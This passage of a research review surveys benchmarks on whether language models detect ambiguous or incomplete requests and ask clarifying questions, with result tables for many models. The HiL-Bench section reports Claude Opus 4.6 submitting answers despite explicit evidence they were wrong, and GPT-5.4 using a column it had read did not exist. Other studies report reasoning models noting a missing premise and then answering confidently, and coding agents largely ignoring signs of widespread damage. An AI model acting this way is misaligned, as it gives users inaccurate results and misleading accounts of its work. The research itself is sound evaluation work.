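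GPT-5.1 did much better in a simulated household, where the incomplete requests lacked an object or a destination ("put a mug somewhere"). It noticed 48% of these gaps, and 94% of its requests for clarification were justified. One likely reason is that an agent can buy a wallet without knowing the color, but can't finish the task if it doesn't know where the mug should go. The type of gap also matters in programming. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which tested models without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o asked about every ambiguity in numerical precision, but no model asked about more than one in eight ambiguities in how a program should compare items.

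### When a gap depends on the model

A request can be unclear to one model and clear to another. A model that infers from the earlier conversation that the user means the 2016 *Jungle Book* doesn't need to ask, but a model that misses the hint does. This is the usual reason to expect better models to ask fewer questions. Tang and colleagues describe an opposite effect.

Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers that a question allows under its different readings, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model knows. The *Jungle Book* question has a world ambiguity of at least two. Under their rule, a model that knows both films (model ambiguity of two) should ask for clarification, a model that knows only the 2016 film (one) should answer, and a model that knows neither (zero) should say that it doesn't know. In their tests on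 AmbigQA, larger and more capable models knew more of the possible answers, so by this rule they had more to ask about.

To estimate which answers a model can reliably give, Tang and colleagues have it list all plausible answers to a question six times. For each listed answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question ten times. The answer counts if the model gives it at least six times and more often than any other. The number of answers that passed this test predicted model ambiguity better overall than four existing detectors, most of which performed close to chance. The procedure helped weaker models most. For GPT-5.5, input clarification ensembling recovered the answers more accurately than this procedure did on a curated set of ambiguous questions.

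The strongest evidence for an effect of capability comes from one of their simple baselines, in which the model lists all plausible answers just once. Tang and colleagues compared each list with the correct answers that the same model could give when it saw a fully specified question. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Curated ambiguous questions | Unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
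| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.4 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5 | 87.7 |

A larger store of facts can't fully explain the rise, because the comparison uses only answers the model has learned. The stronger models were better at retrieving the relevant alternatives. They also did better on questions with a single answer, so they weren't just producing longer lists.

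Tests that give each request a fixed label of "ambiguous" or "clear" can mismeasure how well a model notices ambiguity. If a model gives one answer to an ambiguous question, such a test counts this as a failure to notice, whether the model ignored a second reading or had no information about it. Only the first is a failure of detection. Some labels are also wrong. AmbigQA lists "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, though it is a clear request for two facts. Tang and colleagues had to select and correct questions by hand to get 100 reliable ones.

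Fixed labels are still useful because they reflect what happens to the user. Someone who means the 1967 film and is told "Scarlett Johansson" gets a wrong answer with no warning, even if the model knows only the remake and so did nothing wrong by the model-dependent standard.

### Larger models in conversation

A request can stay unclear even after the user has replied. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues that each start with an ambiguous request. At every turn, the model must either ask a clarifying question or answer. It should answer when simulated users reply precisely or refuse to say more, and ask again when they are vague, change the subject, contradict themselves or get a fact wrong.

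The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Luo and colleagues published the figures for turns 1, 2 and 3. They also published second-turn accuracies for each type of user, and the column "turn 2 alone" shows the average of these.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 alone | Turn 2 as published | Turn 3 as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 72.1 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| o3 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 46.1 | 41.4 |
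| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 72.4 | 64.4 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.4 | 57.9 | 50.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.9 | 74.7 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 71.2 | 38.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.1 | 77.1 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7 | 72.1 | 46.7 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6 | 68.6 | 58.0 | 55.0 |

The published figures behind Luo and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy drops markedly as a dialogue continues appear to be cumulative, counting a turn as correct only if the model also chose correctly before it. For o3, multiplying its accuracies on the first two turns, 71.8% and 64.2%, gives 46.1%, the published figure for turn 2, and the same calculation comes within one point for all ten models. When each turn is scored separately, the ten-model average falls only from 77% at turn 1 to 71% at turn 2, compared with 54% in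 the cumulative figures, and two models improve. The published figures for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 rise at turn 3 because these models often kept questioning users who had refused to say more, and dialogues with those users, like dialogues with precise users, end at turn 2.

The evidence on size is also mixed at turn 1, where the small Qwen model beat the large one. Every opening request is ambiguous, so accuracy at turn 1 is just how often a model asks a question, and a model that always asked would score 100%.

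Turn 2 is a better test because the model should sometimes ask and sometimes answer. A model that always asked would score 67%. The larger model scored higher in both families, apparently because it was better at judging whether the reply had supplied the missing information. The small Qwen model answered after 97% of precise replies but asked again after only 37% of vague ones. For the large Qwen model, these figures were 94% and 68%. The small Llama model answered after 48% of precise replies and asked again after 76% of vague ones, compared with 70% and 85% for the large Llama model.

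### Unanswerable questions and longer reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that model size made almost no difference to how models handle questions that have no definite answer. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 such questions. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model passes if it abstains, meaning that it doesn't give a definite answer. It can do this by asking for the weight, but also by adding a caveat or saying that it doesn't know.

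On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. When models abstained, they were usually right to, so their main problem was answering when they should have abstained. Models that answered ordinary questions more accurately weren't reliably better at abstaining. Accuracy and abstention improved together on math problems with missing information, but on questions about events after a model's training data ended, more accurate models abstained less.

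Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on math and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest. They also gave one of the reasoning models, s1.1, between 512 and 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. More reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on two sets of math problems stayed flat or got worse. Results were mixed when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

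However, the models often mentioned the uncertainty in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. A test that looks only at the final answer can therefore underestimate how well models detect ambiguous or incomplete requests.

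Reasoning models had mixed results in the dialogues of Luo and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 asked a clarifying question after about 85% of the opening requests, compared with about 65% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without extended reasoning. At turn 2, R1 was slightly less accurate. Results were also mixed in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which withheld part of the input from models that handle both images and text. With reasoning switched on, the models reported insufficient input more often, and the share of correct reports stayed the same, so they caught more real gaps but also raised more false alarms. They still missed most gaps. On a film dataset, they called 24% of the inputs insufficient, though restoring the missing part changed 78% of their answers.

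### Why size helps in some tests and not in others

The studies conflict partly because some prompt the model to look for a gap and others test whether it points one out unprompted. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 both ways, with reasoning switched on, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in math, history and science. In one version, they added two sentences telling the model to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain if it was not.

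| Model | Answerable questions correct | Correct abstentions, no instruction | Correct abstentions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.7% | 53.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.6% | 47.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 47.8% | 78.7% |

Without the instruction, the larger models solved more problems but abstained slightly less. With it, abstention improved with size. The instruction's two sentences contain no information about any particular question, so the larger models must have been able to notice many gaps that they normally passed over. The reasoning text supports this, since Qwen3-4B still made up an answer more than 40% of the time when it had explicitly noted that a premise was missing.

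The same distinction fits the other results on model size. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly counted unprompted abstentions and found no benefit from size. Larger models did better when Tang and colleagues asked for a list of possible answers and when Luo and colleagues required a choice between asking and answering.

Prompting a model to check for ambiguity or missing details is not always enough, however. Direct judgment stayed near chance on both sets of text questions in the tests by Chen and colleagues, although noisy labels may have hidden some ability on the set from AmbigQA. GPT-5.1 overlooked most of the missing shopping details despite instructions to check for open choices at every step. Greater capability seems to help most when the alternatives are facts the model knows, such as two films with the same title, and less when the model has to realize that a user probably cares about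 something the request doesn't mention.

Comparisons between generations don't show steady progress either. *VB* (2026) tests whether models can tell what is visible in an image and lets them abstain. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14. The much older GPT-4o scored 0.728 overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.727, and GPT-5 0.625. The newest model in any of these detection studies is GPT-5.5. In a customer service study, GPT-6-Astra made large gains from few questions, which suggests that newer models may notice gaps better, but the study measured the results of asking, not how many gaps the model overlooked.

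## Why models guess when they could ask

Language models often label a question as ambiguous when someone asks them to judge it, yet answer the same question without asking what it means. Su and Cardie measured both behaviors on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. In one test, ten models labeled each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. In the other, they answered it, and a judge model recorded whether the response contained a clarifying question. These are the results for seven of the ten:

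| Model | Ambiguous questions labeled correctly | Clear questions labeled correctly | Ask rate, ambiguous questions | Ask rate, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
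| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models labeled at least 60% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but none asked about more than 5% of them.

The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than those labels suggest. GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. On an even mix of ambiguous and clear questions, the best model would have labeled only 62% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model that asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question ambiguous would often ask unnecessarily. That is a reason to ask sparingly, but it hardly explains why GPT-4.1 asked about only two of the 575 ambiguous questions. The prompt, which told the models to answer, may be part of the explanation. Su and Cardie also suspect that training rewards direct answers more than clarifying questions.

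Adding Wikipedia passages about the question to the prompt made the models ask for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, the ask rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude Haiku and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude Sonnet. When GPT-4o labeled questions as clear or ambiguous, the passages raised its accuracy on clear questions from 38% to 64% but lowered it on ambiguous ones from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie conclude that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't check whether the passages support several readings. If so, an agent working with many files and search results might be especially prone to guessing.

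The models were old when the study came out in May 2026. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4.1, and Su and Cardie list the Claude models as version 3.5 in most places and 4.5 in one table. Within the Claude family, Haiku, the smaller model, asked for clarification on roughly 28 ambiguous questions and 23 clear ones, while Sonnet did so on about 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one. The larger model asked less often and targeted its questions better, though about 14 requests is a small sample.

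### Coding agents with someone to ask

A coding agent can build many steps on a single wrong guess, so it has more reason to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to reduce each of 500 real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test, to a vague summary. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full issue.

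The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. To measure how much answers helped, the researchers therefore told the agents that the user had hidden details and required them to ask. All six models then resolved significantly more issues than they had from the summary alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%.

| Model | Issues resolved when required to ask | Questions per issue |
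|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 2.6 |

The percentages combine the published results for issues where the agent learned which files to change and issues where it did not.

Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Sonnet 3.5 recovered about 80% with nearly the same number of questions. Sonnet 4 apparently made better use of the answers, though it was also allowed up to 100 steps per issue, compared with 30 for Sonnet 3.5. Haiku 3.5 is a much weaker programmer than Sonnet 3.5 but recovered a similar share, so using answers well is partly a separate skill from programming. Llama 3.1 recovered only 54%. It asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and got little useful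 information from the replies.

In a second experiment, asking was optional. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, along with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction told it to ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check carefully for missing information first, and the strong one said that its success depended on having all the details. The table gives the ask rates under the neutral, moderate and strong instructions, in that order:

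| Model | Asked when it had only the summary | Asked when it had the full issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 58% / 82% | 8% / 10% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 91% / 90% | 0% / 24% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 10% / 34% | 0% / 2% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 17% / 6% | 30% / 8% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 91% / 94% | 46% / 95% / 93% |

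Encouraging models to ask helped some of them, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and made DeepSeek ask less. Within the Claude family, the larger and newer models were better at asking when they needed to. But skill at the task doesn't ensure that a model will ask. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good as Sonnet 4 at resolving complete issues, never asked. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had to give it a separate phase in which it could only ask questions. Even when the user told it which files to change, it still tended to search the code for them, as if following a fixed routine.

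The summaries kept only about 18% of the original words on average, so the missing information should have been easy to notice. Real vague reports more often include error messages or pieces of code. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked later would count as not asking.

### Giving one agent the job of looking for gaps

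If models fail to ask because they are occupied with the task, having a separate agent look for missing information might help. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an incomplete version of the same software issues. One agent wrote the code, and another looked for missing information. Together they resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and came close to the result with complete instructions. They asked few questions on simple issues and more on complex ones. Both setups used the same model, so the single agent was evidently not using its full ability to find gaps.

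The idea helped less in a later test. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tried it on programming tasks from ClarifyCodeBench, with low reasoning effort and at most five questions per task. They measured the questions themselves instead of the finished programs:

| Model | Precision, single agent | Recall, single agent | Precision, with gap-finding agent | Recall, with gap-finding agent |
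|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.6% | 14.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.3% | 15.1% | 34.3% | 20.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 41.8% | 16.0% | 37.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 33.1% |

The second agent raised recall and lowered precision for every model, so the average F1 rose only from 25.3% to 27.3%. The tasks involve writing short programs, where a second agent may help less than in a large codebase.

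In the two single-agent columns, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5-mini found almost the same share of the gaps, but GPT-5.5's questions were nearly three times as likely to address a real gap. This implies that GPT-5.5 asked well under half as many questions. It wasted much less of the user's time, but it still guessed at about 85% of the gaps.

*ClarEval* (2026) gives an example of this difference in aim. Three models received a vague request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle an ID, and took three turns to get to the sort order. CodeLlama-70B, the weakest of the three, sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking.

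The models could have generated most of the questions they left out. When Fang and colleagues had them generate candidate questions repeatedly, all four covered most of the real gaps within about four rounds. But each round also added many useless questions, so precision fell. A model that doesn't ask may therefore be able to generate the right question but unable to distinguish it from the many that aren't worth asking.

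### Gaps that appear during the work

In the tests above, the request already has a gap when the agent receives it. Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench so that most gaps become apparent only as the agent explores a codebase or database. Its 300 tasks are split evenly between software engineering and writing database queries, and most contain three to five gaps. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in racing data doesn't define "quick", and neither does the database. The agent can use a tool to ask the simulated user a question at any point.

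Newer models do far better on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* than those available in spring 2026, according to its leaderboard in early December 2026. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks passed with the question tool |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
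| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3% |

Progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7's 41.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5, though both differences are small enough to be chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47.8%, ahead of the Pro version's 38.5%. Over several generations, however, the improvement is far too large to be chance.

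A model passes a task only if it resolves every gap, so the best models must now be finding many more gaps than their predecessors. They aren't necessarily asking fewer questions, since wasted questions don't lower the pass rate. Some of the improvement may also come from practice on this kind of task, since two-thirds of the tasks are public.

The original study shows how the older models failed. In the table, "complete information" means the agent received all the missing information at the start.

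| Model and type of task | Passed with complete information | Passed with the question tool | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |
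| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |

Several of the older models score higher on the leaderboard than they did in this study. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, passed 24% of all tasks in the study and 38.3% on the leaderboard. The conditions probably differed, so it is safer to compare scores within one source.

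The pass rates make the models' questioning look worse than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but passed only 39% of those tasks, because passing required finding every gap in a task. Suppose a task has four gaps and a model has a 61% chance of finding each one. It has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt, and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to the actual pass rate, though real gaps are not equally hard to find. By the same arithmetic, a model would need to find about 80% of the gaps to pass 80% of the tasks, so finding about a third more gaps can double the pass rate.

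The simulated user is also stricter than most people would be. In validation, it accepted 91% of valid questions and rejected the rest as irrelevant. It rejects broad questions too, and if a question covers two gaps, it resolves only one. A helpful colleague would answer both parts, so the test can count an efficient question as only half successful.

Trinh and colleagues also published precision and recall for two slightly newer models. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, recall over all tasks rose from 25% to 53%, while precision stayed at 53%. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 improved by asking about twice as many questions, nearly four per task, rather than by targeting them better. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, recall barely changed (49% to 50%) and precision fell from 40% to 36%.

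In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received the database requests and the question tool but had no access to the database or the business documents, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself, but the model had to look for a threshold or a definition to see that it was missing. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of these gaps. But an agent that explores first also has more chances to settle on a wrong table or definition before it realizes it should ask.

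### How the GPT, Claude and Gemini models went wrong

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by the kind of mistake. On database queries, the GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without any sign of doubt. In one run, GPT-5.4 read that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, but used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". In another, it was supposed to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. Being able to ask made little difference to these models because they rarely noticed that they had anything to ask about.

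Claude Opus 4.6 more often identified the problem and carried on anyway. In 20 of its failed database runs with the question tool, it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, and in eight of those it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. It was the only model that sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible before submitting. It also used two to five times as many tokens as the other models, often exploring at length without taking the decisive step. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the pattern matches the earlier finding that reasoning models can mention a missing premise and then answer as if they had it.

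Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited most from being able to ask questions, at least on database queries. Without the question tool, 28 of its failures with other tools came from omitting a crucial call, such as running the query. With the question tool, only three did. Calls with wrong details fell less, from 19 to 14. But Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and only about a third addressed a real gap. On software tasks, the question tool did not help Gemini finish its work.

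All four models found fewer than 40% of the gaps in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the models' knowledge of common engineering practice, which supplies a plausible default for almost any missing detail. A missing company-specific definition, such as what counts as a "quick" pit stop, is easier to notice. Greater knowledge can therefore make a model more likely to guess, even when the guess is wrong for the task.

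*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with commercial coding products, supports this explanation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its instructions initially let it skip a question if it could find the answer in the codebase. When the researchers withdrew this permission and ruled out even implicit answers, Claude Code stopped suppressing questions and passed more tasks. It had apparently been treating patterns in the code as answers to questions that only a person could settle. The same change made no difference for OpenAI's Codex, which was already asking roughly as many questions as it was going to.

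### When guessing is reasonable

People guess too, often for good reasons. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* examined 100 conversations between pairs of Minecraft players, in which one player described a structure and the other built it from blocks. The conversations contained 40 ambiguous references, such as "the red end" of a structure where either end could be meant. Only one came close to being the subject of a later clarifying question. The builders asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about missing task details, such as the color or direction of the blocks.

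They also often placed the blocks first and then asked, "like that?" This makes sense when the other player can see the result and a mistake takes seconds to fix. But one builder who was told to do "the same thing on the other side" went ahead and later had to make extensive changes. A language model given the same conversation asked whether to mirror the blocks across a particular plane.

The language models in this study asked more than people did about ambiguous wording and less about the task. For 16 ambiguous references to objects or places, the human builders asked no relevant questions, DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters asked three, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion asked five. The researchers attribute the models' questions to reasoning, but their evidence is thin. Llama 3.3 asked the most questions overall, 383, even though its developer didn't train it to reason at length before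 answering. Telling the older Llama 2 to think step by step raised its total from 276 to 303. Adding a worked example raised it to 327, but the example ended with a clarifying question, so the model may have copied that behavior. The builders' instructions also required every model to ask if anything was unclear, so the comparison doesn't show how often the models would have asked unprompted.

Coding agents sometimes guess well too. In one of the vague issues used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the agent had to decide how a program should interpret two-digit years. Qwen 3 Coder guessed correctly from its knowledge of internet standards and common conventions. Claude Sonnet 4 often made up for missing details by exploring the code and trying several solutions. Either model may have seen some of these public issues during training, which would make its guesses look better than they were.

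HiL-Bench is designed so that guessing fails. Its reviewers rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a standard default, such as three retries, and kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking. The fall from 86% to 5% for GPT-5.3-Codex shows what happens when a model guesses instead of asking and no guess can work. It doesn't show how often users' requests contain such gaps, and where most omissions are harmless, a model that rarely asks could be the better assistant. Tests where guesses can succeed can't distinguish an agent that guessed correctly from one that checked first, because both get the same score.

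Even a model that usually guesses should become more careful when a mistake could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether coding agents do this, using 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems, all based on real incidents. The study varied how clearly each request stated its purpose and identified its target, and how much harm a mistake could cause. It ran five configurations of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. When the agents acted on the wrong target, it was usually because the request had not identified the target clearly. Signs that a mistake would do widespread damage had only a weak effect on the agents' behavior.

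## Choosing the question that helps most

Once a model has decided to ask, it still has to pick the question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates this step with problems that each lack exactly one fact, so one good question makes them solvable. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must find how many she has left. It can ask nothing, ask how many eggs Janet had at first, or ask how many she ate. Only asking about the starting number helps, because the problem already gives the number she ate.

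Most of the test is harder than this. The logic problems give rules about a person called Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, she is stubborn". The model has to find the one unknown property that would settle whether she is, for example, pleasant. The planning problems show part of an arrangement of blocks, and the model has to ask for the detail that determines the shortest way to rearrange them. Logic problems have 38 variables on average and planning problems have 46, compared with 3.5 for maths problems.

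These are the shares of problems for which each model chose a correct question, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Maths word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 27% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 29% | 20% |
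| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 71% | 29% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 41% | 26% | 14% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 50% | 0% | 11% |

The two reasoning models at the top did best on logic and planning. Size helped less consistently. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the cheaper Flash on all three sets, but when the maths problems were written as equations, Pro scored 48% and Flash scored 97%. Among the Gemma models, the largest was the worst at planning.

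Li and colleagues then checked whether the models chose badly because they couldn't do the underlying reasoning. They restored the missing fact, had each model solve the complete problem, and examined its choice of question only for the problems it got right. GPT-4o solved 2,275 of the 7,500 planning problems. It chose the right question for 33% of those, compared with 24% of the full set. Being able to solve the problems helped, but GPT-4o still chose the wrong question for about two-thirds of them.

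On logic, the filter changed almost nothing, and GPT-4o stayed at 27%. But a model passed the filter if it solved at least one of several versions of a problem, and the answer to a complete logic problem is only "true" or "false", so a model that guessed would usually have passed. The planning result is stronger evidence because a model is unlikely to find a correct plan by luck.

A model can solve a complete problem by working forward from the known facts, but to choose a question it has to work backward from the answer it needs to the facts that could settle it, then check which of those are still unknown. A simple search program that did this to a depth of ten steps chose correctly in 99.8% of logic problems and 94% of planning problems. The difficulty for language models was therefore keeping track of many possibilities at once.

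Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. The format also made the task easier, since the model only had to pick the right question from a list. *MIRA-Math* (2026), a later test with incomplete maths problems, requires the model to write its own request, precisely enough for a second model that has the missing fact to accept it.

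### Larger and smaller models on the same tasks

Real tasks are usually missing more than one detail, and an agent that asks about the wrong one may spend hours on the wrong job. Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, where agents use a variety of software tools, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs. They ran agents on each version to see whether the missing detail mattered. In 121 versions the agents always failed without it, and in 94 the results varied. In the other 70, about a quarter of the total, the agents reliably worked it out for themselves and didn't need to ask.

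Each cell below gives the ask rate, the gain in success rate from being able to ask (in percentage points), and the gain per question:

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% / 31.0 / 0.15 | 48% / 7.1 / 0.08 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% / 32.0 / 0.17 | 79% / 5.9 / 0.04 | 11% / 0.0 / 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% / 26.0 / 0.16 | 18% / 4.8 / 0.24 | 12% / 4.0 / 0.06 |
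| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% / 21.0 / 0.15 | 32% / 4.2 / 0.10 | 0% / −1.0 / 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% / 32.0 / 0.07 | 87% / 6.5 / 0.04 | 81% / 22.0 / 0.08 |

The published ask rates seem to count a task if the model asked a question in at least one of three runs. On tool use, Opus asked in 188 of 300 runs (63%) and Sonnet in 167 (56%). These rates fit the gains per question better than 73% does.

On office work, the more capable model in each family asked questions on fewer tasks and gained more per question. Opus gained twice as much per question as Sonnet, and Gemini 3 Pro gained more than twice as much as Flash. On tool use, however, the gains per question were almost the same within each family, and Gemini 3 Pro asked more often than Flash.

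The office result is also fragile. There were only 85 office tasks, so Opus's 1.2-point lead over Sonnet in total gain amounts to one task. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 is based on about 20 questions. The main difference between the models is that the stronger ones needed fewer questions for roughly the same small gain. However, the stronger models also gained more per question on a measure of partial progress. Opus gained 0.09 points per question and Sonnet 0.04, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.11 and Flash made less progress when it could ask than when it couldn't.

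GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model on all three tests. A judge model found unnecessary questions in 38% of the tool-use runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something, compared with 22% for Sonnet, 15% for Opus, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet also often put several questions in one message. The Gemini models more often asked too little, which the judge found in 31% of Flash's runs with questions and 27% of Pro's.

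But GPT-5.2's persistent questioning helped on software repairs. Sonnet succeeded on 79% of the incomplete tasks without asking and did no better when it could ask. GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, slightly above its 88% on the complete versions. A user who cares mainly about finished repairs would have been better served by GPT-5.2, even though it asked too much.

These ask rates are specific to the setup. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which also used tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, while Gemini 3 Flash never did.

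Pu and colleagues also tested whether a model adjusts its questions when told how busy the user is. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks with four different prompts. One didn't describe the user, and the others described a supervisor waiting to answer, someone doing other work but available, or an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Progress is the share of a task's intermediate goals that the agent reached.

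| User | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available, doing other work | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Not described | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

Sonnet asked 80 more questions with the supervisor than with the undescribed user and gained 2.3 more points, or about 0.03 per extra question. With the executive, it asked 62 fewer questions than with the undescribed user and gained 6.6 fewer points, or about 0.11 per dropped question. Its average gain per question was 0.13 with both the executive and the undescribed user. The warning made Sonnet ask fewer questions, but the ones it dropped were nearly as useful as the ones it kept.

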